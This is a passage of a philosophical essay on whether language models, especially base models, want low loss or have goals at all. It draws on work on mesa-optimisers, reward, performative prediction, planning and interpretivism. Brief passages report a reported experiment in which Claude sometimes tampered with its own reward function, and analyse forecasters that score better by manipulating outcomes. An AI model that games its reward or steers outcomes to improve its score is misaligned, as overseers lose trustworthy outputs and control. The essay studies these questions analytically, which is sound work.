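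The same holds for base models. In use, their output becomes part of their next input, so an ability to choose words for their later effects would be valuable. But in pretraining their predictions never affected what came next, so they had no opportunity to learn this ability. The people who wrote the training texts often chose their words for effect, but that makes no difference. Butlin argues that networks trained by supervision to copy a goal-directed system don't acquire its goals, because instrumental value explains only how the training data came about. On this view, a system can still be an agent after its weights are frozen. DQN remains one when its learning is over, because the right kind of learning produced its dispositions.

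The policy-gradient equation doesn't refute this argument, because Wu and colleagues derive it by treating each token as a complete episode with one action. That makes training a *bandit problem*, in which actions earn rewards but never change the situation, and Butlin denies that systems which only solve bandit problems are agents. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* also cautions that a gradient rewritten in terms of the model's own choices still comes from contexts the model did not write. Pretraining could therefore be a kind of reinforcement learning that doesn't produce goals.

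Butlin's condition may be too strict for desires, though. An infant who learns which of two spoons has the sweeter food presumably wants the sweet taste, even if choosing a spoon never affects what comes next. Butlin offers the condition as an account of minimal agency and says it isn't meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Failing the condition is evidence against a desire for low loss, but it isn't conclusive.

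In a sense, pretraining also rewards processing that is useful later on. To predict "Vienna", the network draws on its earlier processing of "Danube", so the optimiser adjusts that earlier processing too. Some internal steps therefore exist because they contribute to later predictions. But these steps only affect how the network arrives at its probabilities, and the probabilities don't affect the training text.

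A training method called RLP comes closer to what Butlin requires. In *RLP* (2025), the network writes out a thought before it predicts the next token, and the reward is how much this lowers the loss compared with a baseline that predicts without thinking. If the thought raises the probability of "Vienna" from the baseline's 0.25 to 0.40, the reward is 1.386 − 0.916 = 0.470. The thought is an output that becomes an input, and training reinforces it for its effect on a later prediction. But the thought doesn't change the text that follows, so it is debatable whether the network is interacting with an environment or only with its own notes. If its notes count as an environment, there is a much better case that this network has the goal of predicting well than that an ordinary base model does.

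### Being selected for an effect and wanting it

Training selected the network for its low loss, but something can be selected for an effect without wanting it, as Papineau's example of chocolate showed. It can also lack desires entirely, as plants do, even though natural selection shaped them.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the distinction to machine learning, separating what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a cap isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do this. The program that updates a network's weights is an optimiser. The trained network might be one too, but its learned objective, which they call the *mesa-objective*, may then differ from the *base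 objective* used in training.

They imagine a system trained to reach the door of a maze, in mazes where all the doors are red. It might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and it would get the same reward during training either way. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would reveal which it had learned.

We can construct a similar pair of networks for the Danube. One has learned an association between the river and the cities on it, and turns this directly into a probability of 0.40 for "Vienna". The other has the same association, but it represents the loss and chooses whichever probability it expects to make the loss smallest. Both give "Vienna" a probability of 0.40, so both have a loss of 0.916 on this sentence, and the loss provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

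The second network's desire for a lower loss makes no difference to its predictions. Suppose it estimates that "Vienna" has a 40 per cent chance of coming next. If it outputs 0.40, and we lump all other tokens together, its expected loss is 0.673. If it outputs 0.90, its expected loss is 1.424. No output does better than 0.40, so the second network calculates its way to the same output that the first network produces directly. The desire could make a difference only if predictions could influence the text, which they can't do here. Training sometimes leaves needlessly indirect computations in place, so this doesn't prove that no base model has such a desire, but a low loss isn't evidence that one does.

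Research on the insides of language models has so far found more mundane things. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, describes a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The network tracks the number of characters as a position on a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by something like a rotation. The network represents the length of a line even though its task is next-token prediction.

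Some internal states look more like goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines models carrying out tasks with several steps, such as writing a sorting program. The network repeatedly computes its current sub-goal from the task description and its progress from the text so far, and compares the two to produce the next token, moving on when the sub-goal is complete. The state that encodes the sub-goal comes and goes, causes behaviour and ends when it succeeds, so it is closer to a basic desire than anything in the training step. But because the weights are frozen, success doesn't make the network more likely to act the same way the next time it has that sub-goal. The sub-goal is also to write part of a program, not to have a low loss.

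Even training by explicit reward need not produce a desire for the reward, as AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that were active, such as recognising trash and picking it up. It would strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot had such thoughts and they contributed to its action. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" and says that a similar lesson holds for loss. If so, the Danube update strengthens whatever helped the network predict "Vienna", which is more likely to be an association between rivers and cities than a thought about the loss.

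In a later essay, Turner retracts part of the argument. He had assumed that early in reinforcement learning, a system would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already learned about rewards from its pretraining texts. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

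Redwood Research takes the possibility more seriously. Its *Fitness-Seekers* discusses models that pursue reward over a whole episode and models that pursue only the return on a single action, and notes that the two would typically behave alike. Turner's concession matters less for base models. A network may well be able to represent loss functions late in pretraining, because its training texts discuss them, but thinking about the loss still wouldn't help it predict, for example, where the Danube flows.

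### The training process as the owner

Perhaps the desire for a low loss belongs to the training process. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the updating program is an optimiser whether or not the network is, although they consider it a straightforward algorithm rather than an intelligent agent. The training process is also a better candidate than the network on Schroeder's theory, because it uses a measure of success to drive learning.

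The training program does less well on Whyte's test. The gradient could serve as the internal state, since it causes changes to the weights and disappears when the loss reaches a minimum. But success doesn't strengthen the program's tendency to make those changes. The simplest version applies the same rule at every step, so it fails the test at the same point as the thermostat. More elaborate optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so earlier steps do influence later ones. But each gradient goes into the average whether or not the step it produced lowered the loss.

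In the rat, hunger causes lever-pressing, and food strengthens that same behaviour. Training differs, even if we count the training process and the network as one system. The gradient causes a change of weights, but the behaviour that grows stronger is predicting "Vienna".

Suppose we overlook this and grant that the training process desires a lower loss. Its beliefs would then be the states that combine with this desire to cause its actions, which are changes to the weights. The best candidates are the entries in the gradient, which would be beliefs about the slope of the loss function, such as "a small increase in this weight would raise the loss".

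The update lowers the loss because the next word in the text is "Vienna". If the sentence were "The Danube flows through Paris", the same procedure would raise the probability of "Paris" and lower the loss just as effectively. The river's actual course makes no difference to this, so any belief that a desire for lower loss gave the process would be about the text. That includes the network's association between the Danube and Vienna, which we might count as one of the process's beliefs because it also helps determine the update.

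The training process's desire also could not help explain why the network adds "Vienna" when a user types "The Danube flows through" a year later, because training has ended by then.

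## A predictor that can influence what it predicts

In the Danube example, wanting a low loss made no difference to a network's predictions, because the predictions couldn't change the text. But when a base model generates text, its predictions can affect what comes next, because each new token becomes part of the next input. A network that wanted a low loss would then have a reason to steer towards text that is easy to predict, and researchers can look for signs of this.

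Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored the idea in his 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine that forecasts whatever people ask about, and trains it to reduce its errors. People act on the forecasts, so the forecasts affect what happens. The characters argue about whether the machine will come to favour forecasts that make the world more predictable.

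The machine would need more than a wish for accuracy to distort its forecasts. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagined a machine whose model of the world includes Predict-O-Matic, but that doesn't recognize Predict-O-Matic as itself. Such a machine might know that people act on Predict-O-Matic's forecasts and still have no reason to distort its own.

### When an inaccurate forecast scores better

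Suppose a ticket site publishes a forecast *q*, the probability that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry, so the actual probability is

*p* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

The forecaster receives the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The average score is

*S* = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

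| Forecast | Actual probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.689 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.667 |
| 0.835 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | −0.729 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is accurate, but someone who cared only about the score would choose 0.8 over it. The best scores come from forecasts of about 0.835 and, by symmetry, 0.165.

An inaccurate forecast scores better here because it makes the outcome less uncertain. An accurate forecast of an event with a probability of 0.68 would score −0.627, which is 0.066 better than an accurate forecast of a coin toss. Forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.68 lowers the score by 0.040, which still leaves it 0.026 better than the coin toss forecast.

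The log score is *strictly proper*, which means that an accurate forecast has a better expected score than any other. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without this assumption, strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcomes of yes-or-no questions.

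*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. If the influence has a known limit, a scoring rule for questions with two possible answers can be designed to keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. No rule can guarantee this for three or more answers, and a language model chooses among at least tens of thousands of tokens.

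Even a forecaster that had to be accurate might have a choice of forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. The expected log score is −0.673 for 0.6 and −0.325 for each of the other two, so a forecaster seeking the highest score would avoid 0.6 but wouldn't care whether the bank was very likely to fail or very likely to survive.

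A base model generating text has even more influence than these forecasters. If the sampling program draws tokens at the network's own probabilities, then *p* = *q*. Every forecast is then accurate, and the network gets the best score, zero, when it is certain of one token. A network that wanted a low loss and believed its predictions determined the next token would therefore put all its probability on a single token, no matter which. Base models don't do this, since random sampling usually produces different continuations of the same prompt.

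### What training on fixed text rewards

A forecaster that already wants a high score has a reason to manipulate. Whether training would produce such a forecaster depends on which slope the updating program follows. In the concert example, the full slope of the average score is

d*S*/d*q* = (*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.6 ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

The first term is the effect of changing the forecast while the concert's chances stay the same. The second is the effect of changing those chances. At *q* = 0.8 the terms are −0.75 and +0.83, so a program that follows both will push the forecast up towards 0.835. A program that waits for the outcome, takes it as given and adjusts the forecast to fit follows only the first term, on average, so it will bring the forecast back down towards 0.5.

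Oesterheld and colleagues argue that gradient training on sampled outcomes therefore tends towards accurate forecasts, whereas policy gradients would follow both terms. They add that training on sampled outcomes could still favour manipulation indirectly, for example if developers tried many learning methods and kept whichever had the highest total score on outcomes that its forecasts had influenced.

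In pretraining the second term is zero, because people wrote the text beforehand. But as with "Danube" and "Vienna", the loss does reward processing that helps with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate this reward from the rest. Let *θ*ᵢ be the weights at work at position *i*, which are the same at every position, and let *ℓ*ⱼ be the loss at position *j*. The slope of the total loss is

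Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂*ℓ*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* reward processing at one position that helps with a later prediction. No term rewards making the text itself easier to predict.

An example that Evan Murphy and a co-author suggested in 2022 shows the difference. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training texts. An ordinary English sentence follows it 9,999 times, and a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter *a* follow it once. If a network could choose how to go on, it could lower the total loss by choosing the symbol. The symbol's probability of 1 in 10,000 means a loss of 9.2, but the string after it adds almost none. At 3.3 per token, a realistic figure for a small model, just three ordinary tokens add 9.9.

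Pretraining does not reward the network for favouring the symbol. If the network raised the symbol's probability to 0.5 and halved all the others, its loss on the next token would rise by 0.69 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The following sentences would be just as hard to predict.

### Tests for steering

Murphy and a co-author called a model *myopic* if it generates each token using only what it learned from lowering the loss on the next token. A non-myopic model might accept a higher loss now for a lower total over several tokens. They knew of no earlier public experiment on whether language models make this kind of trade.

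They tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, and four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each of 1,088 prompts asked the model to choose at random between a toxic option and a helpful one, labelled A and B. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. The letters themselves are harmless, so a preference seemed to require anticipating the text that would follow. All four base models showed almost no preference on average, while three of the four InstructGPT models leaned clearly towards the helpful option.

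The experimenters later realised that a myopic model could show the same preference if the letter A picked up a bad association from the toxic words next to it. A bigger problem with using their result as evidence about loss is that the test didn't vary how predictable the two options were, so a base model that wanted predictable text had no particular reason to favour either. The experimenters proposed a separate test of base models, using rare tokens such as the strange symbol, but warned that it would require thoroughly searching enormous training sets.

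*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* takes a more direct approach by having the system play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step. A language model might cooperate only by imitation, though, because its training texts describe many people who give something up for later gain. One suggestion in the discussion of *Testing for consequence-blindness* was to make the test very different from the training texts, perhaps by using an invented language.

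### Planning ahead

A commenter on *Steering Behaviour*, the post that reported the 2022 test, objected that any good language model must look beyond the next token. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. When the commenter asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence about an orange predator from India, it was more likely to write "a", as in "a tiger". For an orange ape from Indonesia, it was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an". The commenter suggested that this was because people disagree about which goes with "orangutan".

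Murphy replied that inferring "orangutan" helps the model predict "an", the token it has to predict now. The model doesn't sacrifice accuracy on "an" to predict "orangutan" better. This seems right, and it applies to most of the later research. A model can represent later words without trying to make them easier to predict.

In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine measured how much networks prepare for later tokens. They trained some networks normally and others with the *j* > *i* terms removed, so that training never rewarded a position for helping a later one. On an artificial task that required adding up ten earlier calculations, the normal networks succeeded and the restricted ones did hardly better than always answering zero. On real text, a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with restricted training. A network that couldn't draw on earlier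 positions had a loss of 5.33, so restricted training kept nearly all the benefit of context. This is because the features that help with the present token mostly help with later ones too.

When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with model size. Those models are tiny by current standards, and later work found clearer cases of looking ahead. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found a representation of "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line, and suppressing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

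*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with improvisation, in which a model writes a line token by token and looks for a rhyme only at the end. A plan must be present early and influence the words leading up to the planned one. Reading off the coming word from a network's activity doesn't establish that influence, because the network might not use that information, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also stresses. For example, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) could often tell from some models' activity at the end of a prompt which animal would appear in the next sentence. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

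Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, including base models. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at one token near the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After they pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

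They also removed the first line and the final rhyming word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyming word more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading up to it. This was true even of the base models, which rhymed less reliably than their post-trained versions.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" that help it choose "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely. In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models. But the new words in the middle of the second line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old ones had.

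The two teams may disagree less than it seems, since they used different tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads up to its own rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a changed line leads up to a changed rhyme better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen also did their detailed work on post-trained models. For the base versions they report only performance. The base versions did slightly better than the post-trained models at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing "is" after a subtraction that leaves one animal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because under teacher forcing bad planning has no consequences for the model.

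The model itself wrote the words "bathed in a golden", which make "light" easier to predict. A desire for low loss would produce this kind of steering, but so would learning to predict human poems well, because human poets also set up their rhymes. To show loss-seeking, we would need evidence that a base model makes its text more predictable than the human text it learned from.

### Repetition loops

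Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence or phrase, especially when the sampling program always picks the most likely token. In a loop where each token has a probability of 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01 per token. If a network wanted its future text to be easy to predict, entering a loop would be a very good way to achieve that.

A simpler explanation is that the network has learned from texts that repeat themselves, such as song lyrics, computer logs and web pages full of boilerplate. A text that has repeated a phrase three times is likely to repeat it again. Suppose that after a phrase has occurred twice, 60 per cent of similar human texts repeat it. A network that matches this frequency gives repetition a probability of 0.6, but a program that always picks the most likely token will repeat the phrase every time. Each repetition makes another more likely, so the program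 may go on repeating the phrase indefinitely.

In this case the sampling program causes the excess repetition, while the network's probabilities are accurate. A more elaborate program, *beam search*, keeps several possible continuations and looks for one with a high total probability. Another commenter on *Steering Behaviour* pointed out that adding beam search would remove almost all of a model's myopia within a sentence. This wouldn't change the network's weights, so this kind of foresight is not evidence of a desire in the network.

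Ordinary prediction errors might still cause some loops even if the program sampled at the network's own probabilities. A network that slightly overestimates how often people repeat themselves will occasionally produce an extra repetition, and each one makes the next more likely. After a few repetitions, the text may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's predictions are less reliable on such text.

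Researchers could test whether loops come from error or from seeking low loss by measuring the probabilities the network gives to repetition in text that people wrote. If the network has a general tendency to overestimate repetition, it should do so whether or not the repetition would make the rest of the text easier to predict. If it seeks low loss, it should overestimate repetition mainly where that would make the rest easier to predict. Without such a comparison, loops are weak evidence of any desire.

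### How to read a result

A convincing positive result would need a base model that gives a token more probability than the training texts warrant because the text that follows it is easy to predict. An invented language could help rule out imitation and habit. A long prompt might introduce a rare word that always begins a predictable string, then later give that role to a different word. If the model assigned too much probability to the first word and then switched to the second, predicting the next token less accurately each time, neither imitation nor ordinary next-token training would easily explain it.

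This would be good evidence that the network had a goal. Success semantics could then use the goal to give content to other states. For example, the state that led the model to favour the new word might be a belief that this word begins a predictable string.

But the goal might be predictable text, or just repetition, instead of a low loss. Predictable text and a low loss usually go together, as in the maze example with the red doors, and no program calculates a loss while the model writes. The model's weights are also still frozen, so it could meet Whyte's requirement that success strengthen the behaviour only if we counted what it picks up from earlier in the prompt as learning.

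A negative result would count against a desire to make future text predictable, but not against other desires, such as a desire to finish a rhyme. It also wouldn't rule out a network that wants a low loss but treats the text as fixed, much as Maxwell's machine doesn't account for its own influence. Such a network would never steer the text, even while writing it, so tests of steering couldn't distinguish it from a network with no desires.

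## The chess computer and the chatbot: desires ascribed to explain behaviour

Under Whyte's test, a desire must be a state inside a system that causes behaviour and goes away when satisfied. Interpretivists don't require such a state. They think a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. This standard is considerably easier to meet, and much of the case for desires in language models depends on it.

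### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version of interpretivism, used the example of a chess computer. Frankish explains in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) that Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what such a machine will do. From the *physical stance*, we calculate what happens in its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its makers intended, so we expect legal and fairly good moves but can't tell which ones it will make. To guess the next move, an opponent has to take the *intentional stance* and ask, for example, whether the computer wants to capture a bishop or thinks it should bring its queen out early. This means ascribing the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and expecting it to act rationally on them.

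If ascribing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and no simpler method works as well, Dennett holds that the system really has them. They needn't correspond to separate parts of the machine. Dennett adds that we should not ascribe richer contents than the predictions require. We may treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but not as having beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell these apart from other things. The thermostat failed Whyte's test because success doesn't strengthen its behaviour, but Dennett doesn't require it to.

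Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation of this kind: its predictions should be accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by a "desire" to fall fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. Explaining a person's behaviour by a desire for coffee does much better, since we can predict that she will stop after several cups and want more tomorrow. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but we would predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table than by ascribing beliefs to it.

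### Stalnaker's paired definitions

In 1984, Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). An agent desires an outcome when it is inclined to act in ways that would tend to produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. It believes something when it is inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if that belief and its other beliefs were true.

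These are nearly Whyte's two principles. The words "tend to" replace Whyte's guarantee of success with something closer to Nanay's higher chance of it, and the mention of other beliefs allows for actions that fail because another belief is false. More importantly, Whyte began with internal states that cause actions and asked what they are about, while Stalnaker described how a whole agent is disposed to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) accordingly classes Stalnaker's view as dispositionalism, a close relative of interpretivism. Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of interpretivism is even closer to success semantics. In that summary, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

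Stalnaker's definition of desire refers to the agent's beliefs, "whatever they are", and his definition of belief refers to the agent's desires with the same phrase. On their own, the definitions therefore have the circularity that Whyte introduced basic desires to escape.

### Many beliefs and one goal

Frankish applies Dennett's method to chatbots, deliberately choosing a theory that is generous to them. In an informal experiment, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it answered no, and it placed the bride in Berdychiv too. It also answered that if a woman called Sally wanted to see where her favourite author was married, and that author was Balzac, she should go to Berdychiv.

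From the design stance, we could predict only that ChatGPT would give suitable replies. To predict their content, Frankish argues, we have to ascribe to it the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. We still can't predict the exact words, just as we can't predict a thirsty animal's exact route to water. The method failed in another trial, where ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris, but it works often enough that Frankish is willing to ascribe millions of beliefs to the system.

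Beliefs don't lead to action without a desire, so Frankish asks what ChatGPT wants. People usually speak because they want to inform, persuade, warn or comfort someone. Dennett's method ties desires to needs, and Frankish finds no need that ChatGPT would meet by informing anyone. It doesn't have to keep itself alive, reproduce or win other people's cooperation. It sounds like someone with such needs because its training texts came from people who had them. Frankish concludes that it has no communicative desires.

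But we can't treat ChatGPT as acting on beliefs unless we find some desire to ascribe to it, so Frankish returns to the chess computer. The simplest desire to ascribe to the computer is a desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. Similarly, he proposes that ChatGPT wants to play the *chat game*. In this one-player game, the player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply with text that would count as cooperative in human conversation. The rules, which Frankish takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, are that a reply should be suitably informative, truthful or well-evidenced, relevant, and clear. A user can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

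On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a good move. It believed this partly because it believed Balzac was married there. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but only one goal.

Frankish also considers whether the goal might be to predict the next word. He allows that two interpretations can both fit a system, but he thinks this one would be far less useful. To predict the answers about Balzac, we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in that conversation, and working these out would mean taking the design stance again. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about a model told that Lu is a professor of French history. We could correctly explain why it says that Lu teaches students and reads French by citing its training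 data and weights, but that explanation would be very hard to use. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes what it was told about Lu.

Frankish's argument from needs proves less than it seems to, because a chess computer has no need to play chess either. If a lack of needs ruled out desires, it would rule out the computer's desire to play. The deciding consideration is parsimony. We should ascribe a richer desire only if it improves our predictions, and whether it does can change as the systems change. Today's assistants refuse some requests, which Grice's rules don't predict, and some edit files and run programs. Frankish ascribes richer desires to people because their speech is part of a wide range of other behaviour, and assistants that act on computers are beginning to show such a range. But these abilities depend heavily on post-training, so they don't strengthen the case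 for ascribing richer desires to base models.

### From the chat game to continuing a text

Frankish discusses chatbots, but the chat game doesn't fit a base model, which may respond to a question with four more questions instead of cooperating. We might therefore give the base model a different game, in which it has to continue any text plausibly. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* similarly proposes that the broad goal of a language model is to model text, much as the goal of humans is reproduction. But this comparison weakens the proposal, since people often want things other than reproduction, like the chocolate in Papineau's example.

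Ascribing to a model the desire to continue a text plausibly lets us predict at least some of its behaviour. Suppose the prompt is a careless school essay that has already put Balzac in the wrong century, and it breaks off at "He was married in". A system that wanted to tell the truth would favour "Berdychiv", while one that wanted to continue the essay plausibly would give "Paris" a fair amount of probability. Base models do tend to carry on in the manner of the text they receive.

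A desire to continue text plausibly would have to be a desire for continuations in about the same proportions as people write them, not for the single most plausible one, because the network spreads its probability roughly as human texts do. Repetition loops don't fit this desire, but an interpretivist could count them as lapses. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a person's speech errors don't show that she has no beliefs or desires. Alternatively, the desire could belong to the network and the sampling program together, but then changing the sampling settings might change what the system wants.

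A more serious difficulty is that the desire never varies. A desire for coffee explains why someone goes to a café at nine and not at noon, but a base model continues every text it receives, and its desire to do so never fades. Its desire resembles the apple's in this respect, though it is more informative because, together with beliefs about how various texts go, it predicts which continuation will appear. But almost all of that predictive power comes from the beliefs. The desire adds only that the network will do what training has made it do, which we could already predict from the design stance.

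The same is true of the chat game, since Frankish bases it on what developers train chatbots to do. By interpretivist standards, a base model may well want to continue texts plausibly. But our main reason for ascribing this desire is that the beliefs need some desire to combine with, so the desire is a poor starting point for working out what the beliefs are about.

### Unstable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether language models have desires. They don't think it matters that a model acts only by producing text, since people also do a great deal through text. They describe a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which chatbots played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 proposed more generous splits after playing the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence in coding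 agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. However, the agents get their goals from users and usually start each session with no memory of the last. Their training may also have given them a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt can greatly alter what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to the same end. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs.

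*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The paper argues that we may ascribe beliefs and desires unless we find good reason not to. This is a reasonable reply to objections based on isolated mistakes, but it is less helpful if the system's whole purpose seems to change with the prompt.

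Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to answer the threat. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that one agent wants only to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The other is to look for a stable goal behind the changing behaviour, such as pleasing the user. The model's inconsistent statements would then be evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs.

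A base model has no user to please, but it could have a stable desire to continue texts. A system with this desire should write about chess after a text about chess and in verse after a poem. We would therefore expect it to be sensitive to prompts, although the same sensitivity counts against a lasting desire to win or to help. If we treated each text as a separate agent, we could ascribe more interesting desires, such as a desire to finish a sonnet. But these might belong to the sonnet's imagined author and not to the network.

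### Quasi-desires and full desires

David Chalmers avoids the question of whether ascribed desires are real. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says a system has a *quasi-desire* if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire, and likewise for a *quasi-belief*. Interpretivists use the same conditions for real desires, but Chalmers does not claim that meeting them is enough for a real desire. He calls these quasi-states "cheap". A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has a quasi-desire to cover the apartment.

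In the abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns the quasi-desires to something tied to a conversation thread rather than to the model as a whole. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far. Different computers may carry out different steps.

Congdon objects that the notion of a quasi-desire applies too easily to be useful, since even ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to learn about its user. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that interpretivism itself ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. But Lederman and Mahowald's criteria exclude ELIZA, so how easily a system qualifies for these states depends on how demanding a standard of explanation we adopt.

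In a comment on an essay by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein describes a view that he and Lederman call "objective interpretationism". On this view, beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. Goldstein therefore sees no need to speak of quasi-desires, since nobody would call the plates merely "as if" objects. The comparison shows that if something is useful in explanations, that can be good evidence that it exists. But geologists also think of plates as pieces of rock that push against each other, while beliefs and desires, on Goldstein's view, need not correspond to any separate structure inside the system.

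If we share Chalmers's caution and ascribe only a quasi-desire to a system, Whyte's principle can give us only the conditions under which its quasi-belief would be quasi-true.

### Arguments from what models can say

Lederman and Mahowald have a further argument for real attitudes, based on new names. A model asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name might call the French revolutionary Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training texts, where nobody used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without training from human feedback could also introduce names well enough, so the argument may extend to base models. They present the argument as some evidence for attitudes, not proof, and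 take seriously the possibility that the name gets its reference from readers.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues more directly, in Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, that language models can answer questions and make suggestions, and therefore have beliefs and desires. The inference is natural because we don't usually say that people have answered a question unless they meant to respond to it. But Frankish would deny that a move in the chat game is an answer in this sense. The premise that models answer questions is even harder to defend for a base model, which may write an answer only because the text looks like a page of questions and answers.

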